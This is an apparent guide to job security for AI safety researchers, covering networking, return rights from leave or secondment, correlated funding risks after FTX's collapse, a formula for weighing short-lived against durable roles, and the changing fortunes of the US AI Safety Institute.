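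The executives chose whom to call, so they presumably avoided people who disliked them, and the study measured advice, not job offers. *Selecting the Most Valuable (vs. Most Preferred) Dormant Ties* (Walter, Levin and Murnighan, 2015) does list referrals among the benefits of reviving old contacts. Reconnecting can also go badly, a problem that *The Reconnection Process* (Rondi, Levin and De Massis, 2024) studies. A call about a shared technical problem is probably easier for both sides than one that opens with a request for work, which is a reason to make a few technical calls while still employed.

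### Staying known in machine learning and policy

Technical researchers can keep a place in mainstream machine learning without leaving their jobs by submitting papers to the main conferences (NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR) and reviewing other people's. Reviewers deal mostly with anonymous authors, so they make contacts through discussions with senior reviewers and by attending the conferences. Open-source work brings more direct contact. Someone who fixes bugs in a widely used testing tool, for example, becomes known to engineers at companies that rely on it. A joint project with a university group builds contacts with academics and may lead to a visiting post, which usually provides colleagues and library access but no salary.

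Policy researchers need contacts in more than one party and more than one agency, since an election can remove a whole set of officials at once. Standards committees depend less on elections, and their members often work for software companies, manufacturers or regulators, all possible employers. The international committee on AI standards, SC 42, takes experts through national bodies such as the British Standards Institution. A European committee, JTC 21, is drafting standards to support the EU's AI Act.

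Fellowships place people inside government for about a year. In the US, TechCongress places technologists in congressional offices, the American Association for the Advancement of Science places scientists across the government, and the Horizon Institute for Public Service focuses on AI and other emerging technologies. A fellow gets to know many more officials than an outside adviser does, but has to find another job when the fellowship ends.

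The hours below are rough guesses, and leave out the research itself.

| Activity | Hours a year |
|---|---|
| A call each month with an old or distant contact | 12–20 |
| Reviewing for one large conference | 20–30 |
| Meeting staff from both parties and several agencies | 25–50 |
| Small, regular contributions to an open-source tool | 40–100 |
| Coordinating a joint project with a university group | 50–100 |
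| Serving on a standards committee | 60–120 |
| Turning finished research into a conference paper and presenting it | 80–150 |
| A visiting post or government fellowship | Several months to a year, often full-time |

The expected-loss formula can be used to estimate how much time networking is worth. In the earlier example, halving the job search saved $3,000 a year, which justifies up to 60 hours a year if an hour is worth $50. Monthly calls and one round of reviewing fit easily within that limit. A standards committee probably doesn't, unless the employer wants someone on it anyway. Nobody knows whether 60 hours of networking would halve a search, so it is safest to start with the activities that take the least time.

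### Three kinds of return right

A return right is a formal promise that a person on leave or secondment can go back to a former employer. It is the strongest outside tie because it can replace the job search. The unhedged worker in the earlier example had an expected loss of $10,000 a year. A return right that cut the search to one month and prevented any lasting damage would reduce that loss to $1,000. A one in ten chance that the old post has gone would raise it to only $1,900. A return right can also protect someone who wants to leave because the new job has changed.

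| | University leave | British civil-service secondment | Assignment to a US agency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who stays the employer | The university | The home organisation | The home employer, though the agency may also appoint the person temporarily |
| Who pays | The host during unpaid leave, the university during a sabbatical | Usually the home organisation, which bills the host | Whatever the two employers negotiate |
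| How long | Often a year, renewable once | Often up to two years | Up to two years, plus up to two more |
| What the person can return to | The same post, if tenured | Usually a post at the same grade | The old post or a comparable one, if the agreement includes this |

**University leave.** A professor applies to the department for leave, usually months ahead, and the university sets the dates. Scott Aaronson, a computer scientist at the University of Texas at Austin, took a year's leave in 2022 to work on AI safety at OpenAI, then extended it for a second year. In May 2024, a few months before he was due back, OpenAI disbanded the safety team he had worked with, and he returned to his university. David Duvenaud of the University of Toronto similarly led a team at Anthropic that tested models for dangerous behaviour, then went back to his professorship.

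The right to return in these cases depends mostly on tenure. A researcher on a grant may also get leave, but the right to return rarely outlasts the grant. Anyone going to a company should settle beforehand who will own their inventions, because the university and the company may both claim them.

**Civil-service secondment.** The home organisation, the host and the secondee sign an agreement that covers pay, dates and how each side can end the secondment early. A British civil servant who comes back is normally entitled to a job at their old grade, though perhaps in another team. People can also be seconded into government. Yarin Gal, a machine-learning professor at Oxford, kept his university post when he became research director of the AI taskforce that the British government set up in 2023. The European Commission, whose AI Office oversees the most capable models, has a similar scheme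 for national experts. Their home employer, usually a public body, keeps paying their salary, the Commission adds a daily allowance, and the secondment normally lasts no more than four years.

The Intergovernmental Personnel Act, a US law, lets federal agencies exchange staff with universities, state and local governments, federally funded research centres and some nonprofits. Companies can't take part. A nonprofit qualifies only if one of its main functions is to provide services such as research or advice to governments, or to universities concerned with public management. A think tank that advises agencies on AI might qualify, but a charity that studies the inside of neural networks probably wouldn't. Participants must have held a career position with their home employer for at least 90 days, which excludes students in temporary research jobs.

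A person on assignment either stays the home employer's employee for most purposes and keeps its benefits (a "detail"), or becomes a federal employee for the period, usually while on leave from the home employer (an "appointment"). Either way, the agency can pay all, some or none of the cost, and the work can be part-time.

Outsiders on temporary assignment to the government have a weaker guarantee of returning to their old jobs than federal employees sent elsewhere. OPM's *Intergovernment Personnel Act*, guidance from the government's personnel office, says the agreement "should specify" an outsider's right to return to the old position or one of comparable pay, duties and seniority. The binding rules, in eCFR's *Temporary Assignments Under the Intergovernmental Personnel Act (IPA)* (2006), state such a right only for federal employees. Those employees must then serve the government for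 as long as they were away, or repay its costs other than salary and benefits. A university researcher should therefore check that the agreement includes a right to return before signing it.

Either organisation can end an assignment at any time, but should give 30 days' notice if possible. An assignment also ends automatically if the person leaves or loses their job at the home organisation. The programme is a safe way to try government work, but it is a poor way to move into it because OPM tells agencies not to use the programme for career changes or to offer outsiders permanent posts.

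All three arrangements expire. At a constant hazard rate of 0.2 a year, a new job has a 67% chance of outlasting a two-year right to return. If it does, the person must either go back while the new job is going well or stay without the protection. A professor who may want to stay can ask about part-time leave or an unpaid affiliation before the deadline, though neither guarantees a full salary later.

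### When the old employer can't help

A return right helps little if the old employer is also in trouble. The National Science Foundation (NSF), which funds much of US academic research, relies on academics on temporary loan from their universities, often under the Intergovernmental Personnel Act. Harvey and Hiar (2025), in *‘Handcuffed’: NSF travel freeze threatens to drive out talent*, reported that a travel freeze was keeping some of them from basic parts of the job. A month later, the agency told staff it was abolishing all 37 of its divisions (Mervis, 2025, *NSF faces radical shake-up as officials abolish its 37 divisions*). *NSF initiates more layoffs amid major agency shake-up* (E&E News) described a memo with plans to cut the temporary workforce, which includes these academics, from 368 people to 70 positions.

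People with tenure could return to their university jobs. But Zhang (2026) reported in *Astronomy, Materials Science Awards Plummet at NSF* that by September 2026 the NSF had issued over 40% fewer research grants that year than in recent years. A returning professor would still have a salary but might not be able to pay a research team, and a researcher who depended on grants might have no job to return to.

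A manager who informally promises that "there will always be a place for you here" may mean it, then leave or lose the budget without the person finding out. A written promise should state the grade, the pay, the date by which the person must decide, and what happens if the employer reorganises. If the employer refuses to write this down, the person can plan as if no promise existed.

A large network can also depend heavily on one funder. Suppose an evaluator knows 40 people at 15 organisations, but one foundation funds 12 of those organisations. If that foundation changes its priorities, most of the 40 may be looking for work too. A more useful measure is the number of contacts who could still hire, or recommend someone to an employer that could, if the largest funder withdrew. Policy fellowships can have the same weakness. Horizon's early money came largely from Open Philanthropy, now called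 Coefficient Giving, which was also the biggest funder of AI safety.

### Political association

A contact or former employer that helps someone get work with one political camp may hurt their chances with another. In April 2026 the US Commerce Department chose Collin Burns, a former researcher at OpenAI and Anthropic, to lead the government's AI testing centre. MeriTalk cites a *Washington Post* report that the department asked him to resign after the White House realised he had worked for Anthropic. Straight Arrow News' *Third AI leader out in a year* also attributes his removal after four days to his ties to the company.

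The Commerce Department gave a milder account. Mitchell (2026), in *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher*, reported that Burns was still onboarding when the department chose someone else, and that an official thanked him for his willingness to serve. Both accounts of the timing could be true, since someone four days into a job may well still be onboarding. They give different reasons, but the department's explanation that it had decided to go in another direction doesn't rule out the one in the press.

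Burns's case was unusually prominent, but the risk extends beyond people who have worked for Anthropic. *How ‘Effective Altruism’ went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain* (Forlini, 2026) reports that the Trump administration has attacked effective altruism for promoting AI "doom". Many AI safety organisations have taken money from donors in that movement, so a fellowship or grant on someone's résumé can link them to it whatever they believe. Technical posts may also carry this risk, as PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) reports that officials at the testing centre had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. A post under one administration may also count against someone when the other party returns to power.

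A former employer's reputation is hard to hedge against because nobody can remove a job from their past. Friends in both political parties can at least warn a candidate for a government post that their record will be a problem. Before resigning from their current job, the candidate can ask who still has to approve the appointment and try to keep the right to return until that person approves it.

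### What outside ties do to the work

Sixty hours a year is only about 3% of a full-time job. The more serious objection to outside ties is that people may change what they work on to keep them, perhaps without noticing. Conference reviewers tend to like clear gains on familiar tests, so a researcher who needs papers accepted may drop an awkward question about AI systems that don't exist yet. A policy researcher who wants to stay welcome in many offices may stop mentioning risks that sound strange there.

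Sharing safety research outside a company can also increase its influence, though that isn't always good for safety. In 2017, safety researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind presented a method at NeurIPS for training AI on people's judgements about which of two behaviours was better. Companies later used versions of it to make chatbots follow instructions, so the idea spread much further than it would have in an internal report. But it also made chatbots more useful and profitable, and some people in AI safety think it sped up the race to build powerful AI.

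Outside criticism is a better reason to keep these ties. In 2018 researchers at Google and elsewhere tested popular methods for highlighting the parts of an image that a model relies on. Some methods produced much the same picture after the researchers replaced the model's learned settings with random ones, so the highlights could not have revealed what the model had learned. A small community that already trusts a method might take years to try such a test. The study by Levin and colleagues also offers some support for seeking outside criticism, more directly than for job hunting, because the executives' old contacts gave them useful, unexpected advice about their current work.

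The pull towards mainstream priorities is a reason to choose outside ties carefully. Researchers can review papers, maintain a testing tool and call former colleagues without changing the questions they work on. Writing for a particular conference or political office is more likely to change those questions. If a researcher would not have chosen either of their last two projects without that audience, their effort to protect their career is already taking away from their safety work.

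## Shocks that hit the job, the savings and the fallback together

A person with savings, a saleable skill and a wide network is better protected if the three are unlikely to fail at the same time. Insurers call the risk of losses happening together correlated risk. If one event can take away the job, the savings and the fallback, having all three protections helps little more than having one.

### A pool of four people

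80,000 Hours once suggested a community insurance scheme, using the example of four people who each have a one in four chance of losing their job within a year and would need $20,000 if they did. Instead of each saving the full amount, they could each pay $5,000 into a common pot, because on average only one of them will lose their job.

The average hides a lot of variation. If the four risks are independent, the chances in any one year are:

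| People who lose their job | Chance | Payment to each |
|---|---|---|
| None | 32% | – |
| One | 42% | $20,000 |
| Two | 21% | $10,000 |
| Three | 4.7% | About $6,700 |
| Four | 0.4% | $5,000 |

In about 26% of years, two or more people lose their jobs and the pot falls short. A bigger pool makes a shortfall much less likely. If 40 people pay $7,000 each, the pot can cover 14 claims, and the chance of 15 or more is only about 5%.

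Now suppose that all four people work for charities with the same funder, and that each year there is a 10% chance that the funder withdraws and all four lose their jobs. To keep each person's total risk at one in four, the chance of losing a job in any other year has to be one in six (0.1 + 0.9 × 1/6 = 0.25). The pot now falls short in 22% of years, slightly less often than before. But the chance that all four lose their jobs has risen from 0.4% to 10%, and each of them then gets $5,000 but needs $20,000. Adding members with the same funder doesn't help, because if 40 of them paid in $7,000 each and the funder withdrew, each would only get their own $7,000 back.

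A better pool would include people whose jobs depend on different things, such as a nurse and a tax accountant. But 80,000 Hours pointed out that in any such scheme, somebody has to decide who deserves a payout and who is freeloading. This is harder in a mixed pool, because an AI researcher can't easily judge whether a nurse is looking hard enough for work. Commercial insurance avoids this problem but costs more, and policies typically exclude resignations and often exclude the planned end of a fixed-term contract.

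Like an insurance pool, a person's hedges give less protection when one shock can hit them all. Suppose that in a given year there is a 20% chance of losing the job, a 20% chance that the fallback is unavailable and a 10% chance that savings fall by half. If these are independent, all three happen together in 0.4% of years, or once every 250 years on average. If a single shock with a 5% annual chance causes all three, they happen together at least once every 20 years on average.

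### The FTX collapse

The clearest example so far is the collapse of FTX in November 2022. Earlier that year its founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, had set up the FTX Future Fund, which quickly became a large funder of AI safety. PYMNTS's *FTX Collapse Robs Researchers of Funding*, citing Reuters, reports that the fund had spent $132 million on 262 grants and investments by June. Fortune (2022) lists $13.9 million for the Centre for Effective Altruism and $15 million for Longview, which advises wealthy donors. Some people had quit other jobs to start AI safety projects with money from the fund.

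When FTX failed, the fund's staff resigned and warned that the fund would probably be unable to pay many of the grants it had promised. Some people lost their income. Korbinian Kettnaker, a doctoral student at Cambridge, had to drop out when his funding fell through.

Even researchers who had saved half of a grant couldn't be sure they would be allowed to spend it. US law lets a bankrupt company try to recover payments made in the 90 days before it filed, and in some cases, such as fraud, up to two years before. The Deep Dive's *Future Fund Beneficiaries Still Scrambling Months After FTX Collapse* describes grantees who feared such a demand. In February 2023 FTX asked recipients of its payments to return the money by the end of the month, though it didn't mention the fund's grantees directly.

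The obvious place to apply next was Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving). It paused most new commitments to "longtermist" work, which included AI safety, but continued to honour existing ones and consider urgent requests (*Some comments on recent FTX-related events*). The pause ended around the turn of the year, but Open Philanthropy's standard for new grants remained higher than before. Karnofsky (2023), in *We're no longer "pausing most new longtermist funding commitments"*, gave several reasons, including the loss of FTX's money and the fall in the price of Meta shares, the source of most of Open Philanthropy's wealth. Open Philanthropy later reported that its available assets had fallen by half and then regained half the loss, which would leave them a quarter below where they started.

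Technology companies were cutting jobs too. In the same week that FTX filed for bankruptcy, Meta laid off 11,000 people.

Someone with a Future Fund grant might have planned to apply to Open Philanthropy next, with software work as a fallback. These seemingly separate sources of income were all weaker by the time the fraud at FTX came out, because rising interest rates had been pushing down crypto and technology shares all year. The fraud itself didn't cause the layoffs at Meta. According to its grants database, Open Philanthropy gave $753,162 to support career changes by individual Future Fund grantees, in addition to its support for organisations. If 50 people had shared that sum, each would have received about $15,000, not quite four months' spending for the researcher in the runway example.

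### Who funds AI safety now

Philanthropists give much more to AI safety now, but one funder still provides most of the money. These are rough estimates from mid-2026, based mainly on published grants and funders' stated plans.

| Funder | Given in 2025 | Expected in 2026 | Main source of the money |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $400 million | $1 billion | Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna's Facebook fortune |
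| Longview Philanthropy | $60 million | $350 million | Donors it advises |
| OpenAI Foundation | None | $250 million | Its stake in OpenAI |
| Macroscopic | $30 million | $100 million | Donations and investments |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $35 million | $30 million | Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype |
| Lightcone Commons | None | $20 million | Tallinn, Moskovitz and others |
| Schmidt Sciences | $10 million | $20 million | Eric and Wendy Schmidt |
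| Four smaller funders | $19 million | At least $10 million | Various |
| Total | $554 million | About $1.8 billion | |

Coefficient's share is 72% in 2025 and 56% in 2026. The totals count some money twice because funders also give to one another, and the 2026 figure for Coefficient looks high. Its chief executive, Alexander Berger, told Smith (2026) in *Coefficient Giving's CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom* that he expected it to give about $2 billion to all causes this year. About half of that is for global health charities, according to The Next Web's *The nonprofit that investigated OpenAI's rogue agents runs on a $36m grant*. Coefficient also funds animal welfare and other work, so AI safety can't be getting all of the other billion. If Coefficient gave AI safety $800 million, its share would still be about half.

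The averages also understate how much some employers depend on one funder. Todd estimated in early 2025 that many organisations in the field got roughly 80% of their budget from Good Ventures, the foundation of Moskovitz and Tuna, which gives on Coefficient's advice. He noted that Good Ventures had recently stopped funding several kinds of work, including many Republican-leaning think tanks and many think tanks outside the US. A decision like that can end jobs at a dozen employers at once, even when markets haven't fallen.

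### What a short gap in funding did to researchers

FTX's grantees lost their funder altogether. *Scientific Talent Leaks Out of Funding Gaps* (Tham, Staudt and colleagues, 2024) measured the effect of a much milder shock, a temporary gap in funding. The study covered R01 grants, the standard research grants of the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), which usually last four or five years, and included only those that the NIH eventually renewed. In about a fifth of cases, the new money started more than 30 days after the old money ran out.

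The researchers used university payment records to identify who worked in each lab, then followed those people through tax records from 2005 to 2018. They compared how careers changed after late and on-time grant renewals. Before the grants expired, the two groups' careers had followed similar trends, which makes it more likely that the funding gap caused the later difference.

In labs with only one R01, a funding gap raised the chance of having no US job by 3 percentage points, and the effect lasted at least five years. The rise was 6.1 points for doctoral students and postdocs, while professors showed no clear change. About half of the people who stopped working in the US seem to have left the country. Those who stayed in US jobs earned 20% less than people whose funding had continued. The 20% figure is less certain because it leaves out anyone with even one later year without US earnings.

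Labs with several R01s showed no effect on jobs or pay. Long funding gaps did no more damage than short ones, which suggests that labs with a single grant couldn't cover even a month or two. One lab head told the researchers that a technician had taken another job before the money arrived.

The study covered biomedical researchers. Many people in technical AI safety could earn more elsewhere, so the 20% pay cut probably doesn't apply to them. The three-point figure is small because most people in the affected labs kept working. But every grant in the study was eventually renewed, and a lapsed AI safety grant may not be. A charity that depends on one grant has the same weakness as a lab with one R01, and its junior staff are probably the most exposed.

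The second grant provided a cushion because delays hit one grant at a time. Both grants came from the NIH, so the second would have helped much less if the NIH itself had run short, as it since has to some extent. ITIF's *US brain drain threatens scientific and biopharmaceutical leadership* (2025) reports that the NIH awarded 24% fewer R01s in 2025. In AI safety, a second grant from Coefficient likewise protects a charity's staff against a slow renewal, but a change of strategy at Coefficient could end both grants.

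### Money from AI companies' shares

The next large source of funding may be the companies that safety researchers study. In May 2026 Nan Ransohoff, of the payments company Stripe, estimated that stock-market listings by Anthropic and OpenAI would create about $370 billion in philanthropic assets held by the OpenAI Foundation and by Anthropic's founders and staff. Berger told Smith that spending a tenth of that each year would mean roughly $40 billion annually for all causes. As of September, neither company had listed, and the pledges by Anthropic's seven founders to give away 80% of their wealth aren't legally binding.

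The Next Web argues that this will make outside scrutiny of AI companies depend on those companies' share prices. OpenAI brought in two groups to investigate the attack on Hugging Face, including Redwood Research, a nonprofit with a $36.6 million grant from Coefficient. If AI shares crashed, the budget for such investigations would shrink just when the companies faced the most pressure to cut corners.

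This goes too far as a description of the present, because Coefficient's money still comes mostly from Facebook. But several existing funders also have a stake in AI companies. Tallinn led Anthropic's first large funding round, in 2021, and Moskovitz, Eric Schmidt and Macroscopic (under an earlier name) all invested in it. If a charity has grants from four of the funders in the table, all four could therefore lose money on the same day.

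People may also be less willing to criticise the source of the money. An evaluator whose salary comes from Anthropic fortunes has a reason to worry about publishing a damning report on Anthropic, even if they never worked there. A donor may well welcome criticism of a former employer, though, and Berger insisted to Smith that "We're definitely not the Anthropic Foundation". People who campaign to stop AI development expect to get little of this money.

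Staff at AI companies are also exposed through their pay. Suppose the researcher from the runway example, who has $32,000 in cash and spends $3,900 a month, also has $100,000 in vested shares in the AI company where they work. On paper, they have 34 months of runway. If the shares fall by 60%, that drops to about 18 months, and if the company cancels its next share sale, they have only the cash, which lasts about 8 months. The same crash could lead the company to cut the researcher's team and the safety charities to stop hiring. Selling some shares whenever the company allows it and keeping the runway money in cash protects that money from the crash. Putting it in a fund that tracks the whole US stock market protects it only partly, because a few technology companies make up a large part of the market.

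There are good reasons to think the new money will make AI safety a more secure field to work in. Dozens of new donors could mean more employers and more places to apply after a rejection. Some donors could fund work that current funders avoid, such as lobbying, which US law makes difficult for a private foundation like Good Ventures. Grants are often held up now because there are too few people to assess them. Coefficient's technical safety team tripled its staff in about a year, and its grants rose from $40 million in 2024 to over $140 million in 2025. It says quality did not drop. A charity that receives several years' money at once can also build a reserve.

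The opposing argument is that organisations will hire as if the money were permanent, as some did in 2022. Both arguments can be right, because new money can make the field stronger while leaving each person in it less secure. Suppose a field grows from 1,000 jobs to 3,000 on new money, then loses half of its funding and half of its jobs. It still has 1,500 jobs, more than it started with, but 1,500 people are looking for work at the same time.

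Once a donor has sold shares and given the cash to a charity, a later crash doesn't reduce the gift, but the value of shares promised for next year depends on next year's price. An estimate of how long such a charity's committed money will last should therefore leave out promised shares.

### When outside jobs disappear

The fallback for many people in AI safety is an office job, often in software. *1m+ missing jobs* (Irwin and Brown, 2026) reports that the US now has 1.5 million fewer white-collar jobs, or about 4.5%, than its growth from 2005 to 2019 would have predicted. The figures come from the Burning Glass Institute, which studies the labour market, and RAISE US, a nonprofit that helps workers adapt to AI. White-collar employment has fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy has added 4.4 million jobs. This is mostly because employers have stopped hiring,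 not because they have laid people off. That is worse than layoffs for someone who has just left a safety job, because they need to get hired.

AI is only a possible cause. The researchers also mention higher interest rates and the end of a hiring boom during the pandemic. Axios' *The office job decline may solve a mystery of the 2020s economy* (2026) points out that the main office sectors began cutting jobs well before recent advances in AI. Remote work is another possible cause, and its effect is hard to separate from AI's because many of the jobs that AI could do can also be done from home. RAISE US counts Anthropic and the OpenAI Foundation among its main partners, according to Boak's *AI is plowing through the workplace* (2026), though it isn't obvious which way that would bias the estimate. For a person choosing a fallback, the cause matters less than the trend, except that a fall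 caused by interest rates may reverse.

Beginners have been hit hardest. *Young workers were sold the idea that AI would let anyone do* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that advertisements for beginner software developers fell by 27% in four years, while pay for senior developers jumped. SIEPR, an economic research institute at Stanford, finds no sign of a general "jobs apocalypse" but some evidence that AI is reducing demand for young white-collar workers. A 35-year-old safety researcher may think of themselves as senior but look like a beginner to an employer who wants five years' experience of running software for customers.

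Good figures for machine-learning jobs alone are harder to find. *Workforce in motion* (Ramírez, Ellingrud and colleagues, 2026), a McKinsey report, puts demand for "AI fluency" at 11 times its 2022 level. Using AI tools well is a much more common skill than building models, so this figure is weak evidence of demand for research engineers. The same report suggests that moving to a different kind of work is hard. Roughly 85% of the growing jobs require a credential or certificate, and only about one in seven of the workers who may have to change occupation could do so with little or no retraining. Someone whose fallback is nursing or teaching would benefit from checking how long the licence takes.

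Automation and a crash in AI shares may be less likely to happen together than it seems. If AI improves quickly, office jobs become scarcer, but AI shares would probably rise, and so would the money for safety work. If AI disappoints, the shares fall, but employers need more people. The greater danger is a slump across the whole technology sector like the one in 2022, when funders and software companies cut back at the same time.

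A fallback can also fail while the fallback jobs are still available. In the forum discussion *Are we too cocky with EA funding or EA jobs*, one person describes being happy and effective in ordinary jobs before moving into projects connected with effective altruism. When those projects didn't work out, they tried to go back but found they could no longer do full-time work that seemed to have little impact. They became depressed and anxious and quit, and the same thing happened in their next job. They knew of one other such case. Nobody knows how common this is, but it is a reason to test a fallback with a short contract or a part-time project while the main job lasts.

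### Marking what each shock would hit

A table on one sheet of paper is enough to find the worst overlaps. List the job, savings, equity, housing, visa and fallback, add a column for each shock that seems realistic, and mark what would fail. Suppose the researcher with the $100,000 in shares has since moved to a safety charity in the US:

| | Main funder withdraws | AI shares crash | AI takes over routine software work | Dismissal |
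|---|---|---|---|---|
| Job at a safety charity | Fails | Fails | Holds | Fails |
| $32,000 in cash | Holds | Holds | Holds | Holds |
| Shares in a former employer | Hold | Fail | Hold | Hold |
| Room in a house shared with colleagues | Fails | Fails | Holds | Holds |
| Visa sponsored by the charity | Fails | Fails | Holds | Fails |
| Fallback as a programmer at an AI company | Holds | Fails | Fails | Holds |

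Shared housing becomes unaffordable if the housemates also lose their income and can't pay their share of the rent. This risk could be easy to miss, because a cheap room normally makes savings last longer.

Apart from the job itself, the visa is lost most often, and it is lost every time the job ends. Changing the visa, perhaps by applying for permanent residence, is therefore the first priority, ahead of saving more.

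The fallback and the housing each fail in two columns. The job survives in one of the columns where the fallback fails, so that failure does no immediate harm, but it still needs attention because the researcher would have time to find another fallback. A security job at a hospital would hold up better in an AI crash than a programming job at an AI company, and possibly better against automation too.

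Counting the marks treats every shock as equally likely and every failure as equally bad. If the researcher thinks that in any year there is a 10% chance the funder withdraws and a 15% chance of an AI crash, the crash column should count for more. Losing a visa is also much worse than losing a cheap room. Rough weights are good enough, because the table is for choosing one thing to change next, after which the researcher marks it again.

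The columns are the easiest part to get wrong, because people tend to list shocks they have already heard about. One participant in the forum discussion suggested that people ask what would happen if effective altruism ceased to exist in ten years, and worry only if they would have no useful skills and still need to earn a living. For the researcher in the table, a column for that shock would include the same failures as the column for the funder's withdrawal. The shock might also remove most of the people who could recommend the researcher for the programming job.

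## Choosing between short-lived and durable roles

The expected-loss formula leaves out what a person achieves in a role while it lasts. Someone on a new safety team at an AI company might do more good in one year than they would in two years at a regulator, even if the company dissolves the team after 18 months. The choice depends on each role's impact per year, how long that impact is likely to continue, and what the person could do afterwards.

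### What a role is worth

Four numbers are enough for a first comparison:

- a is the role's impact per year, in any unit that suits both roles.
- h is the hazard rate.
- r is the rate at which later impact loses value. It includes the chance that the period of influence closes, for instance because governments and companies have already made the main decisions about AI.
- W is the exit value, the later impact the person can expect on the day the job ends.

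expected value = a ÷ (h + r) + W × h ÷ (h + r)

The chance of still having the job after t years is e^(−ht), and impact then counts for e^(−rt) times as much as impact today. Multiplying these two factors by a and adding up all future years gives a ÷ (h + r), the value of the job itself. In the second term, h ÷ (h + r) scales down the exit value because the job may end late or not at all. If r is only the chance that the period of influence closes, this fraction is the chance that the job ends before that period does.

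Suppose role A yields 10 a year and has an annual hazard rate of 0.5, so it lasts two years on average. Role B yields 4 a year and has an annual hazard rate of 0.1, so it lasts ten years on average.

| Assumptions | Role A | Role B |
|---|---|---|
| r = 0.1, no exit value | 16.7 | 20 |
| r = 0.4, no exit value | 11.1 | 8 |
| r = 0.1, exit value of 10 for both | 25 | 25 |

Without exit value, the two roles tie when r is one sixth, meaning that the period of influence lasts six years on average. The choice only requires a ratio of yearly impact, which helps because nobody can measure impact in units. To match the durable role, the short-lived one has to yield (0.5 + r) ÷ (0.1 + r) times as much per year, which is 3 times at r = 0.1 and 1.8 times at r = 0.4. A person can at least discuss with people who know both jobs whether they would get three times as much done in the short-lived one.

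Exit value adds more to role A than to role B because A is more likely to end while there is still useful work to do. At r = 0.1, each extra unit of exit value W adds 0.83 to A and only 0.5 to B, so any exit value above 10 puts A ahead. That threshold is low, since a permanent fallback job yielding 1 a year would be worth 10 at that discount rate. Someone who has built a good fallback, or has the right to return to an old job, can therefore reasonably take the riskier role.

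If a person could always move straight into an equivalent job, the hazard rate would not affect the value of a role, which would be a ÷ r, or 100 for A and 40 for B. With a year out of work between jobs, the values would fall to 68 and 37. So instability reduces a person's impact only to the extent that the next job is worse or takes time to find.

### Where the assumptions fail

The formula assumes a constant hazard, but many roles have a planned end. At r = 0.1, a fixed two-year contract with role A's output is worth 18.1. A job that lasts two years on average is worth slightly less, 16.7, because the average includes some long stays whose later years are discounted more heavily. With an exit value of 10, the fixed contract is worth 26.3, compared with 25 for role B. Knowing the end date also lets the person start looking for the next job before the contract ends.

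A durable role may survive while its purpose changes, in which case h is low but a falls. One way to handle this is to count a change of purpose as an ending. If role B has a 0.1 yearly rate of losing its purpose, in addition to its hazard rate of 0.1, its value without exit value drops from 20 to 13.3, which is below role A's.

The formula also assumes impact from the first day. New staff may spend months waiting for a security clearance, learning the code or finding out who makes decisions. The next table shows the results if neither role has any impact at first and neither has exit value.

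| Time before any impact | A at r = 0.1 | B at r = 0.1 | A at r = 0.4 | B at r = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 16.7 | 20 | 11.1 | 8 |
| Six months | 12.3 | 18.1 | 7.1 | 6.2 |
| One year | 9.1 | 16.4 | 4.5 | 4.9 |

A slow start hurts the short-lived role more, because there is a 39% chance that it ends within the first year. At r = 0.4, a one-year delay in both roles is enough to put B ahead. But if the company team can start at once while the government post takes a year to become useful, A scores higher even at r = 0.1, by 16.7 to 16.4.

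Finally, exit value depends on the role. Suppose role A ends in a public dispute and its exit value falls from 10 to 4. A is then worth 20, compared with 25 for B. If A instead leaves the person with rare skills and an exit value of 16, it is worth 30. The same job can raise exit value with some employers and lower it with others, so estimating W requires listing the likely next employers and guessing how each would see the role.

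### The US AI Safety Institute and its successors

The US AI Safety Institute looked like a durable place to work because it belonged to the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a long-established agency in the Commerce Department. The Biden administration announced the institute in November 2023. Elizabeth Kelly became its first director in February 2024, and most of the early leaders joined in April, including Rob Reich, a political philosopher on loan from Stanford at no cost to the government. In *The Role of AISIs in AI Governance*, Reich (2025) recalled that Congress had never authorised or funded the institute, so the department paid for it with "basically couch change".

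The small team got a lot done in its first year. In July 2024 it published draft guidance for AI developers, and later that summer it signed agreements that gave it access to major new models before and after release, according to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*. It then tested two models with its British counterpart and described the results in NIST's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of Anthropic's Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet* and *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of OpenAI's o1 Model*. The American, British and Singaporean institutes also ran the same tests on a model from Meta. NIST acknowledged some of these tests were probably too easy to be informative, though the aim was to learn how to test jointly. In November the institute helped launch an international network with ten government members.

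Reich left just before the new administration took office, partly because the institute's future was uncertain and partly because he had planned other projects for the rest of his sabbatical. Kelly left in February 2025 (Insurance Journal, 2025). In March, Reich said that as far as he knew, most of the staff were still there.

In June 2025 the Commerce Department renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, complained of regulation "under the guise of national security" and promised that innovators would "no longer be limited by these standards", according to MeriTalk. CAISI was to be the industry's main government contact for testing, but it stayed within NIST, which presented the change to its advisory committee that month (NIST, 2025). It also kept testing models, and its published work included research on security weaknesses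 in those from the Chinese company DeepSeek.

Working conditions got much worse in 2026:

- In April, Collin Burns's time as director ended after four days.
- In June, officials told the centre to stop publishing its model reviews while the government implemented a new executive order, according to a *Wall Street Journal* report relayed in Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*.
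- In July, Burns's replacement, Chris Fall, resigned after three months. A department official told Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that his appointment had always been temporary and that a new director would follow within weeks.
- In October, the administration planned to move three senior officials from the centre to the White House, according to Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026). By then the centre had yet another name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI).

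In November the centre still had no permanent director. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) reports that the centre receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of what its British counterpart gets, and that it has lost staff. If pay and overheads came to $250,000 a person, that budget would cover 40 people and leave nothing for computing. Critics worry that the White House could mute the centre's findings. Others think being closer to the president could bring it more attention and money.

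Much of the early work continued after the institute was renamed. Companies still cooperate with the centre through relationships that began in 2024, and XenoSpectrum, a Japanese technology site, reports that Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI later signed testing agreements too. According to Reich, the arrangement serves the companies because they can say they aren't assessing their own work. The agreements gave both sides a reason to continue, whoever was in office, but publication stopped when officials withdrew their permission.

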